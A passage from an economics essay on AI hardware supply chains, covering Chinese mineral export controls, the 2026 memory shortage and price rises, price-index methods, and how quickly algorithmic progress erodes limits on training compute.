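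Gallium's score already treats a whole country as a single supplier. This is reasonable for export restrictions, since Beijing can refuse licenses to every Chinese refiner at once, but it means the scores for minerals and chipmaking steps measure different things. A government can also have authority over a company without being free to use it as it likes. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security and on other countries for its chipmaking tools, so it could hardly cut off its main customers without risking both.

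### Lost supply and higher prices

A supplier that controls a step can refuse to sell or can charge more. Akimitsu argues that refusal is the greater threat, because most inputs make up little of the final product's cost. If an input accounts for a share θ of that cost, then for a given recipe

percentage rise in product cost = θ × percentage rise in input price

Suppose gallium accounts for 0.1 percent of the cost of making a device. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the device costs only 0.9 percent more to make, but a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the device.

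TSMC's wafers account for very little of an AI chip's price, so a tax on them would do little to reduce the number of AI chips. Limiting how many wafers TSMC may process for AI chips would reduce that number directly.

Memory is a large exception, because a supplier can hurt its customers through price alone. Doubling the price of memory would raise what leading designers spend on chip components by about two-thirds. Akimitsu makes the claim about upstream inputs in general in the abstract, but works it out only for minerals and electricity in the paper.

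### China's refineries

Chinese companies refine most of the world's supply of several minerals the AI industry needs, though often little of the ore is in China. The table shows Akimitsu's index by country at each stage.

| Mineral | Ore in the ground | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
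| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

Concentration rises at every stage, so most of it comes from where companies built refineries rather than where the ore is. China, for example, has only about 1 percent of the world's cobalt ore. Other countries could build refineries too, but an established rival can cut prices until a newcomer gives up. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived.

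China has used this position in its technology dispute with the United States. It began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023, and in 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States. China suspended the ban in November 2025. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to the American military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

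Two weeks earlier, China had also extended its pause on rare-earth restrictions by two months, ahead of an expected meeting between the two countries' presidents (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). Such short extensions let China bring the restrictions back soon if Washington tightens its rules on chips.

Restricting gallium would hinder AI less than one might expect from its concentration index. AI processors are made of silicon, and gallium matters more for power supplies, radio chips and the lasers in optical connections. The 2024 ban applied to exports to the United States, but most AI chips come from Taiwan. During the roughly eleven months the ban was in force, packaging and memory limited AI chip production.

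Buyers can also stockpile gallium, because the world produces only about 909 tonnes a year. At an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram, a year of world output would cost about $900 million, less than a twentieth of the price of one leading-edge fab.

Rare earths and tungsten would be harder to do without. The usual replacement for a rare-earth magnet has about a tenth of its magnetic strength. Fabs use tungsten in chip wiring, and manufacturers who try to avoid the metal can usually only use less of it. China mines 79 percent of the world's tungsten, and a new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production. A long embargo on these materials could slow the building of chipmaking tools and data centers, though installed tools would keep running as long as spare parts lasted.

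### What concentration costs

Memory buyers have felt the suppliers' power most. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while the amount sold rose only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by 凤凰网. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high. Customers now compete to secure supply instead of negotiating the price. According to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), long-term contracts cap the price of about half the volume. Without those caps, the increase could have been larger.

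Memory prices were high in 2026 because demand exceeded what the few manufacturers could produce, and no outsider could add capacity quickly enough to bring prices down. Concentration alone doesn't explain these prices, since the same companies had been just as dominant when memory was cheap. DRAM as a whole is also less concentrated than high-bandwidth memory, with an index of about 2,800 compared with 3,900, yet revenue from ordinary server and PC memory rose sixfold while revenue from high-bandwidth memory only about doubled.

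The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolists, each adding its own markup, sells less at a higher price than a single monopolist would. Suppose chips cost nothing to produce, and buyers would take 100,000 a year for free and 1,000 fewer for every $1,000 added to the price. One company that both made and sold the chips would earn the most by charging $50,000 and selling 50,000. If a manufacturer instead sells to a designer and each sets the price that earns it the most, the manufacturer charges the designer $50,000, the designer charges buyers $75,000, and buyers take only 25,000 chips.

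In practice, companies can avoid much of this loss by agreeing on quantities as well as prices, and TSMC doesn't seem to charge Nvidia anything close to a monopoly price. But any remaining markup already slows the growth of compute, even without a government policy to slow it.

Shortages also give chip owners power over anyone who has to rent them. The AI Now Institute reported that small developers had to make deals with the big cloud companies to get computing power, and that even Microsoft rationed its own staff's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that the company was so short of GPUs that it would rather have fewer users.

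Poorer countries have less access to the supply chain. For *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) ran a two-day workshop with experts from industry, universities and government. The participants warned that export controls and the cost of entry shut smaller economies out, and they thought the supply chain's secrecy hides harm to workers and the environment. These are the participants' judgments, though the cost of a modern fab makes the first one hard to dispute.

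The largest risk is a war, blockade or earthquake that stops Taiwan's fabs. AI services would continue on existing chips, but the world would lose most of its supply of new leading-edge chips for years. The United States and its allies would bear most of the loss because they buy most of these chips. China's fabs, which make less advanced chips, would keep running. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore narrow or reverse the American lead in compute that export controls are meant to protect.

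Chips account for about a fifth of Taiwan's economy. Many Taiwanese see them as a "silicon shield", because an attack would hurt the whole world, which gives other countries a strong reason to prevent one. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. That would protect American buyers, but it could also give other countries less reason to prevent an attack.

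The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that American pressure to move production has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. In another analysis, the center says the new American fabs are unlikely to reduce Taiwan's advantages much. Haver Analytics notes that TSMC keeps its leading-edge research and first production runs in Taiwan. If they are right, moving some fabs largely preserves, for now, both the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry and the danger of concentrating production there.

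### Why some people want to keep it

The same concentration is useful to anyone who wants to govern AI through hardware. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that chipmakers sell only to companies that can show they use AI safely and ethically. Such a rule could work only if refused buyers had few other suppliers to turn to. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, and a condition that TSMC enforced would reach almost every buyer.

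That advantage shrinks when governments use it. Since China restricted gallium exports in 2023, companies in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States have announced projects to recover the metal. These projects need no new mines, because the ore that aluminum refineries process already contains gallium. One estimate puts the gallium available from existing bauxite and zinc processing at five times current production. If the new plants' owners can survive a price war, China could lose much of its control of the gallium supply within a few years of the plants opening.

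Countries that can't buy EUV machines have an incentive to build their own, but they would probably need more than a decade to do it.

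## Is computing hardware still getting cheaper while other goods get dearer?

For decades, computers got cheaper while health care, education and housing got dearer. In 2026 a memory shortage pushed hardware prices up at record rates, while medical care rose more slowly than prices overall. A company buying new AI chips may still have got more computing per dollar than a year earlier, because each generation's performance has risen faster than its price.

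### Prices since the 1990s

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use): Computers, Peripherals and Semiconductors* (2026) tracks what American buyers pay for foreign computers, accessories and chips, with the 2000 average set at 100. The index fell from a peak of 213.7 in the 1990s to 47.9 in April 2025, according to GuruFocus' *Import Price Index (End Use): Computers, peripherals and semiconductors* (2025), which republishes the series. Hardware that cost $1,000 at the peak would have cost about $224 in April 2025.

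Most other prices rose. Overall, US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000. Medical care and housing prices have more than doubled, and college tuition has risen even faster. Relative to average consumer prices, imported hardware in 2025 cost about a quarter of what it did in 2000.

The fall in hardware prices was slowing long before 2026, though. The import index halved during the 1990s and then took about 25 years to halve again. Imported computers and their parts have a separate index, set to 100 in 2017. It stood at 94.7 in 2019 and 91.2 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Imports of goods* (2024), and at 90.0 in early 2025, according to the bureau's *Imports of goods* (2026). These prices have therefore fallen by less than 1.5 percent a year since 2017.

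### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why such a gap would open up even if hospitals and universities were perfectly run. His best-known example was the string quartet. Playing a Beethoven piece takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with what they could earn in other jobs. Economists call the resulting rise in costs Baumol's cost disease.

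In a hypothetical economy with two industries, computers and nursing, wages are the only cost. A worker earns $200 a day and can either assemble one computer or see ten patients, so a computer costs $200 and a visit costs $20. Over the next decade, better tools let a worker assemble four computers a day, while a nurse still sees ten patients. Computer makers compete for workers until the daily wage reaches $400, and clinics must match it or lose their nurses. A computer now costs $100 and a visit costs $40.

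The price of each product is the wage divided by what a worker produces. Because both industries pay the same wage, it cancels out of the comparison:

price of a visit ÷ price of a computer = computers per worker ÷ visits per worker

The ratio of a visit's price to a computer's rises from 0.1 to 0.4 whatever happens to wages. If a day's pay had stayed at $200, a computer would have fallen to $50 and a visit would still cost $20. The "disease" leaves nobody in this example worse off, because a day's pay still buys ten visits and now buys four computers instead of one.

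Baumol's model doesn't fully explain why other goods have become more expensive. Housing costs also depend on land and building rules, tuition depends on public subsidies, and medical treatment has improved in ways that price indexes measure poorly. The model also assumes that producers can hire and build until prices fall to costs. That is reasonable over decades, but in a shortage output is nearly fixed, so the price depends on what buyers will pay for the amount available. Hardware can then become more expensive even while engineers keep improving it.

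### How statisticians compare different computers

A laptop on sale today differs greatly from one sold in 2000, so a price index has to separate changes in price from changes in the product. The simplest way is to follow the price of one model from month to month. When the maker replaces that model, statisticians estimate what the new features are worth and subtract that amount from the new model's price. Suppose a $1,100 laptop with a faster processor and more memory replaces a $1,000 one, and statisticians value the improvements at $250. The comparable price is $850, so the index falls 15 percent even though the sticker price rose 10 percent.

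The value of the features can come from what the components cost. It can also come from a hedonic regression, which uses the prices of many models to work out what buyers pay for each feature:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + …

If c is 0.2, doubling a computer's memory adds about 15 percent to its price. The method also measures hidden price rises. If a manufacturer keeps a laptop at $1,000 but removes memory worth $150, the buyer pays $1,000 for a machine that would previously have sold for $850, so the index rises about 18 percent.

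A price index that mostly follows individual models can miss much of the progress in hardware, because progress often comes in new models while the prices of old ones change little. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13 percent. Over nearly the same period, the average dollar spent on AI chips came to buy two and a half times as much performance.

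Price indexes can also overstate inflation. Consumer prices for computer software and accessories rose 14.5 percent in the year to May 2026, the largest increase since the series began in 1977 (O'Trakoun, *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, 2026). But statisticians don't adjust the software prices in that index for quality, so when a company adds AI features and charges more, the whole increase counts as inflation. The category also included flash drives. Horwich, in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that storage devices may have caused about a quarter of the category's rise between November 2025 and March 2026. The index is therefore poor evidence about software prices and only partial evidence about hardware prices.

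### What a dollar of AI chips bought, 2023 to 2025

Price indexes for laptops and imported components can't show how much computing an AI developer gets for its money. Epoch AI estimated this directly in 2026 for 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the combined amount that buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ(TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

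Total processing performance (TPP), the measure US export rules use, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it operates on, so a chip does not score higher just by using shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second. At $26,000, that is about 0.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar.

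The average weights each chip by the money spent on it. If buyers spend half their money on H100s and half on a newer chip with twice the performance per dollar, the average is 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar. If they then spend all their money on the newer chip, the average rises to twice the H100's, even though neither chip's price has changed.

Computing hardware has largely continued to get cheaper for a given level of performance. Epoch AI found that inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s and similar chips. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The averages below are calculated from the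 quarterly figures, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The data cover so few generations of chips that the growth rate depends a good deal on how one draws the trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year. In the final quarter of 2025, when most buyers had already switched, the average rose only about 2 percent. Another jump would probably require a new generation of chips, so it would be a mistake to expect 49 percent in any particular year.

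The estimate uses the peak speeds on specification sheets. Real speed depends on software, memory and the connections between chips, and for some jobs a newer chip's advantage is smaller than its specifications suggest. The prices cover only the chip or module, not the server, the building or the electricity. Epoch AI uses one typical price per chip, though large customers pay less than small ones.

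Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap, partly because Epoch AI prices them at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but someone renting one from Google would also pay Google's markup. The series ends in December 2025, just before the sharpest price rises, because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. This is its biggest limitation for judging whether hardware is still getting cheaper.

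### The reversal of 2026

US import prices for computers, accessories and chips rose 26.5 percent in the year to October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Imported Computer and Chip Prices Up a Record 26.5% in October* (2026) repeats a claim by The Kobeissi Letter, a financial commentary service, that this was the largest annual rise in data going back to the 1990s. A lapse in government funding stopped the collection of survey data for October 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *U.S. Import and Export Price Indexes* (2026), which weakens the comparison. The missing month makes little difference, though, because the index reached 61.1 in October 2026, 28 percent above its level in April 2025.

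Hardware in this index was still 39 percent cheaper than in 2000. But a rise of that size cancels about eight years of price falls at the average pace since 2000, and the monthly increase grew from 2.2 percent in July to 3.6 percent in October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that prices of imported capital goods as a whole rose 1.3 percent in February, partly because of computers and chips. This was the largest monthly rise since the series began in 1988. Prices of these goods rose 1.5 percent in October, a new record, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Import and Export Prices Each Rise 1.1% in October* (2026).

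Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026) shows that import prices for semiconductors have risen 39 percent since January, or 33 percent in logarithmic terms. It also notes that import price indexes exclude tariffs and that the dollar was gaining value, which should have made imports cheaper, so neither tariffs nor a weak dollar can account for the increase. Better chips shouldn't explain it either, because statisticians in principle adjust the index for quality. American producers' prices for chips and other electronic components also rose 26 percent in the year to April 2026, the largest rise since at least 1984, according to O'Trakoun.

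Consumer prices for "video and information processing equipment", a category that includes televisions and computers, fell 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 but rose 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026, according to *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (Mehrotra and Waugh, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The category makes up 2.4 percent of consumer spending outside food and energy, so this swing of 18.7 percentage points is enough to raise inflation in that spending by 0.4 points. By comparison, tariffs on all goods together added between 0.2 and 0.4 points.

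EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that by October, consumer prices for computers and accessories had risen almost 6 percent in three months, an annual pace of 25 percent, and smartphones had a record increase. In the year to August, medical care prices rose 1.6 percent, housing 3.0 percent and consumer prices overall 3.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). On these measures the usual pattern had reversed, and computers were more expensive relative to medical care than they had been a year before.

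Prices rose early for developers who rent their chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a 38 percent rise. At those prices, renting enough H100s for a training run the size of Grok 4's would have cost about $800 million in October and $1.1 billion in March.

Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived, because the newer chips compute more cheaply, but Blackwell chips were scarce too. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s to offer even a customer who wanted only 64, and some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its index, but it also sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits when people believe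 chips are scarce. Its figures and the official indexes show prices moving in the same direction, though the official indexes measure something different.

### Why memory ran short

AI companies were building data centers faster than memory makers could expand. Capital spending by the five largest investors was $200 billion in 2024 and could approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to Horwich. Their data centers need ordinary memory for the servers as well as high-bandwidth memory for the AI chips. The memory makers' main new factories won't open until 2028.

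Making more high-bandwidth memory also reduces the supply of ordinary memory, because each gigabyte takes up roughly three times as much wafer area. Phone and laptop makers therefore compete with AI companies for wafers even though they don't buy the same product. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices in early 2026 were about four times as high as a year earlier for the low-power memory in phones, and about five times as high for the standard memory in servers and PCs. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported in 杨's *AI加剧美国通胀？*, some memory prices have risen more than tenfold since the start of 2025.

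A moderate shortage can have such a large effect because a computer is useless without memory and most buyers will pay almost anything for the amount they need. Suppose a 10 percent price rise makes buyers cut their purchases by only 2 percent. Economists would say that demand has an elasticity of 0.2, and then approximately

price multiple = (growth in demand at the old price ÷ growth in supply)^(1/0.2)

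With this elasticity and supply up 4 percent, demand at the old price would have had to grow only about 40 percent to explain the rise in DRAM prices, which reached four and a half times their earlier level in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If demand then stopped growing, 35 percent more memory would bring the price back to where it started. The true elasticity is uncertain, but any low value makes memory prices swing sharply in both directions.

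Device makers passed the cost on to buyers. In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of its computers and tablets, including a 25 percent increase for the iPad Air, and Nintendo raised the price of its Switch 2 game console. Both companies blamed the cost of memory and storage. SemiAnalysis reports that server manufacturers raised AI server prices by much more than component costs had risen, to protect their profits. Some data center operators then delayed or abandoned projects, which reduced the supply of chips for rent. Epoch AI's measure would not include the rise in server prices even if it covered 2026, because it leaves out the server.

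### When a dearer chip is a better buy

An AI chip can cost more than the one it replaces and still make computing cheaper. In constant dollars, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that each dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year, while the price of a single chip rose more than 20 percent a year.

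Performance per dollar gets worse only if prices rise faster than performance. Whether that happened in 2026 depends partly on how much of a chip's price goes to memory. Memory is the largest component cost, but Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's large profit margin. Suppose memory is 20 percent of what a customer pays Nvidia, and 50 percent of what Google pays its partners for a TPU. The table starts with a new generation that would have offered 49 percent more performance per dollar if memory prices had stayed the same.

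| Memory price | Change in performance per dollar, Nvidia chip | Change in performance per dollar, Google chip |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +49% | +49% |
| Doubles | +24% | −1% |
| Rises fivefold | −17% | −50% |

The second row is probably closer to what happened in 2026 than the third, because makers' revenue from high-bandwidth memory only about doubled over the year to the third quarter, and part of that increase came from selling more memory rather than from higher prices. If so, someone who bought the newest Nvidia chips probably still got more computing per dollar than a year earlier, unless Nvidia used the shortage to raise its margin. The chips that looked cheapest in Epoch AI's figures were the most exposed to rising memory prices, because their prices include less profit and memory makes up a larger share.

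Other buyers were worse off. Someone renting an H100 in March 2026 got 28 percent less computing per dollar than in October. Someone replacing an ordinary laptop benefited little from improvements in AI chips and paid much more for memory. So whether hardware was getting cheaper depended on who was buying.

### Temporary squeeze or lasting change?

There are good reasons to expect memory prices to fall. Earlier memory booms ended in gluts because high profits led every manufacturer to build at once, and the factories due in 2028 could cause another. Some of the demand may also be temporary. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies buying hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which worsens the shortage but means they will need to buy less later.

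Goldman Sachs expects the effect on US consumer inflation to peak sooner. It forecasts that prices for software and accessories, a category sensitive to memory prices, will be about 30 percent higher in November 2026 than a year earlier, and that the annual increase will shrink after that. Prices could stay high even as inflation falls. If they stayed at their November 2026 level for a year, inflation in the category would be zero, but buyers would still be paying about 30 percent more than in November 2025.

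The argument for a longer squeeze rests on demand. PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (2026) puts data center investment at more than $700 billion for 2026. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that AI's effect on prices "could be more persistent" than that of a tariff or a war, because the spending may go on for years. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost to use, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. New factories wouldn't end a shortage if demand for memory grew another 40 percent a year while they were being built.

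The tendency of services to get more expensive could change too. In Baumol's example, nursing gets more expensive because nurses can't see more patients. If AI let each nurse see twice as many, the price of a visit would fall relative to computers. Kevin Warsh, now the chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in November 2025 that AI would hold inflation down by making workers more productive. He may be right, but the productivity figures Horwich reviews showed no clear boom by early 2026. The modest rise in medical prices that year isn't good evidence for his argument either, because many things can affect a single year's figure.

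The extreme memory prices will probably not last, because they give three experienced manufacturers a strong incentive to expand. A return to the 1990s, when the price of imported hardware halved within a decade, is much less likely. Official computer prices had almost stopped falling before the shortage began, and new manufacturing processes no longer make transistors much cheaper. AI chips have still improved quickly, and their buyers can spread a chip's high price over a lot of work. Once memory is plentiful again, AI computing will likely start getting cheaper again with each new generation of chips, while phones and laptops get cheaper slowly or not at all.

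## How long does a limit on compute keep working?

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability depends on the price of computing and the amount of computing required. The amount required has fallen faster than the price, because researchers keep finding better methods and training data. A fixed limit on compute therefore restricts developers less each year, whether it keeps chips expensive or bans training runs above a certain size.

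### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Hardware converts dollars into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. Suppose a dollar buys h times as many operations each year, and reaching a given performance takes a times fewer. The cost then falls by a factor of h × a each year, and the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

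years = ln(F) ÷ ln(h × a)

If current trends continue, the capability of a model that costs $100 million to train will cost $1 million after about 3.1 years, a price thousands of companies could pay. Computing per dollar has recently grown 1.49-fold a year, and a widely used estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability threefold a year. Together they cut the cost 4.47-fold a year. If hardware stopped improving altogether, reaching $1 million would take about 4.2 years.

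| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until $1 million, hardware improving | Years until $1 million, hardware frozen | Time gained by the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 5.3 | 9.8 | 4.5 years |
| 3 times | 3.1 | 4.2 | 13 months |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | less than 4 months |
| 60 times | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5 weeks |

Slowing hardware progress can at most freeze it. Halving the rate of improvement would gain less than six months at threefold algorithmic progress. Rising hardware prices would do more, but even they wouldn't stop the cost of an existing capability from falling. If computing per dollar fell 28 percent every year, the drop H100 renters saw in the winter of 2025–26, the cost would fall to $1 million in about six years. So unless algorithmic progress is near the bottom of the range, slowing hardware is a weak way to keep an existing capability expensive.

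A legal ceiling on training runs, stated in FLOP, doesn't depend on prices. A capability that now takes 100 times the compute the ceiling allows will fit under it after 4.2 years if progress is threefold a year, or 2.0 years if it is tenfold (the "frozen" column). To keep holding back that capability, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling every year. Over five years, the total reduction would be a factor of 243 at the slower rate and 100,000 at the faster one.

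Costs have fallen this way before. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that seven years later nanochat, a small open model, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. This is a 600-fold fall, or 2.5-fold a year. The essay's author, who has never trained a language model, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. If those guesses are right, a hundredfold fall took about five years and would have taken seven if hardware had not become cheaper.

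These sums cover only the computing for the final run. A newcomer also has to pay for engineers, data and failed experiments, so $1 million isn't enough to develop a model whose final run costs $1 million.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected 230 models and started from a standard scaling law:

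L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text, and E is the error that no model could avoid. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The other letters are constants. The researchers then let each weight and token count for more every year, and found the yearly rates that best explained why newer models make fewer errors than older ones of the same size. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months.

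This method assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. But some laboratories have both more compute and better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two statistically. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho himself, cites Parker Whitfill's critique that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

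Other researchers choose a level of capability, find the smallest training run that had reached it by each date, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using an index of ten benchmarks. The minimum fell 16-fold a year when taking the median across capability levels, and about 60-fold when taking a weighted average.

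Scher's rates for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, because each trend line is based on only a few models. A single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If the compute required fell fivefold every month, it would fall 240-million-fold in a year. One commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated Scher's results. Without them, the average dropped to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

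Estimates of 3 and 60 can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. Scher's models also went through later stages of training, which have improved quickly since 2023. Scher also measured success on benchmarks, and developers sometimes train models to do well on those. Most importantly, Scher measured how fast others catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. The speed of catching up is the relevant measure for a regulator who wants to stop an existing capability from spreading.

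Epoch AI's best guess for the rate across all stages of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. A hardware freeze would delay the $1 million model by about two and a half years if the rate is 2-fold, and by about six weeks if it is 50-fold. Nobody knows the rate well enough to promise a government how long a given limit will last.

### How much of the progress is really algorithms?

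GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have broadly similar designs. This makes it hard to see how training could have become about a million times more efficient between them, as it would have if efficiency had improved tenfold a year.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by experiment. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but applying the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the period.

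Gundlach and colleagues explain this by two changes that save more compute the larger the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large runs of 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold gain over an LSTM. The other change, in 2022, corrected the balance between model size and training data, which saved another 3.7-fold at that scale. Measured in logarithms, the two changes account for 88 percent of the 2.1-fold yearly progress that the researchers could reconstruct.

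If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer could train the same transformer with more compute each year, without inventing anything, and still appear to make rapid algorithmic progress compared with an LSTM. They calculate that one such series of models shows algorithmic progress of 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs and none when measured against ordinary transformers.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs were so small that the trend has to hold over roughly another hundred-thousandfold increase in compute to reach the scale of 2023. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale can't explain that improvement.

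Better data can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement left over after counting compute. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is close to Gundlach's estimate, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, of 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size with a fixed amount of data.

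These experiments are better controlled than comparisons of finished products, but they omit much of what leading developers do. Patel and Han didn't test text written by other AI models, which many developers now use, or any training after the first stage. They also think that careful data filtering may matter less for large models. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 1.6-fold figure to a leading laboratory, though it may be fairly accurate for someone limited to a small cluster.

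A limit on compute lasts longer if better algorithms help large runs the most, because people who can't make large runs then fall behind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny run by current standards, ten years of algorithmic progress may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware. They also note that an idea useful only at large scale is hard to discover without large experiments, so restricting compute could slow algorithmic progress.

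A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would never have happened if computing per dollar had stayed constant, because researchers found them by trial and error on cheap hardware. If freezing hardware also cut algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the $1 million model would arrive after 6.6 years, compared with 3.1 without a freeze. The freeze would then delay the model by three and a half years, rather than the 13 months expected if algorithmic progress kept its pace. The delay would be this long only if laboratories didn't compensate by buying more chips for their experiments.

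Some of the gain from data comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, and copying it doesn't produce capabilities beyond the original's. If a limit stopped every developer from making stronger models, there would be nothing stronger to copy, so the compute needed for capabilities above the limit should fall more slowly than Scher's figures suggest. This slowdown wouldn't apply to capabilities that already exist, or if some countries ignored the limit.

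### The leaders' head start

Cheaper training helps leading developers as well as those behind them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect and usually reach new capabilities first.

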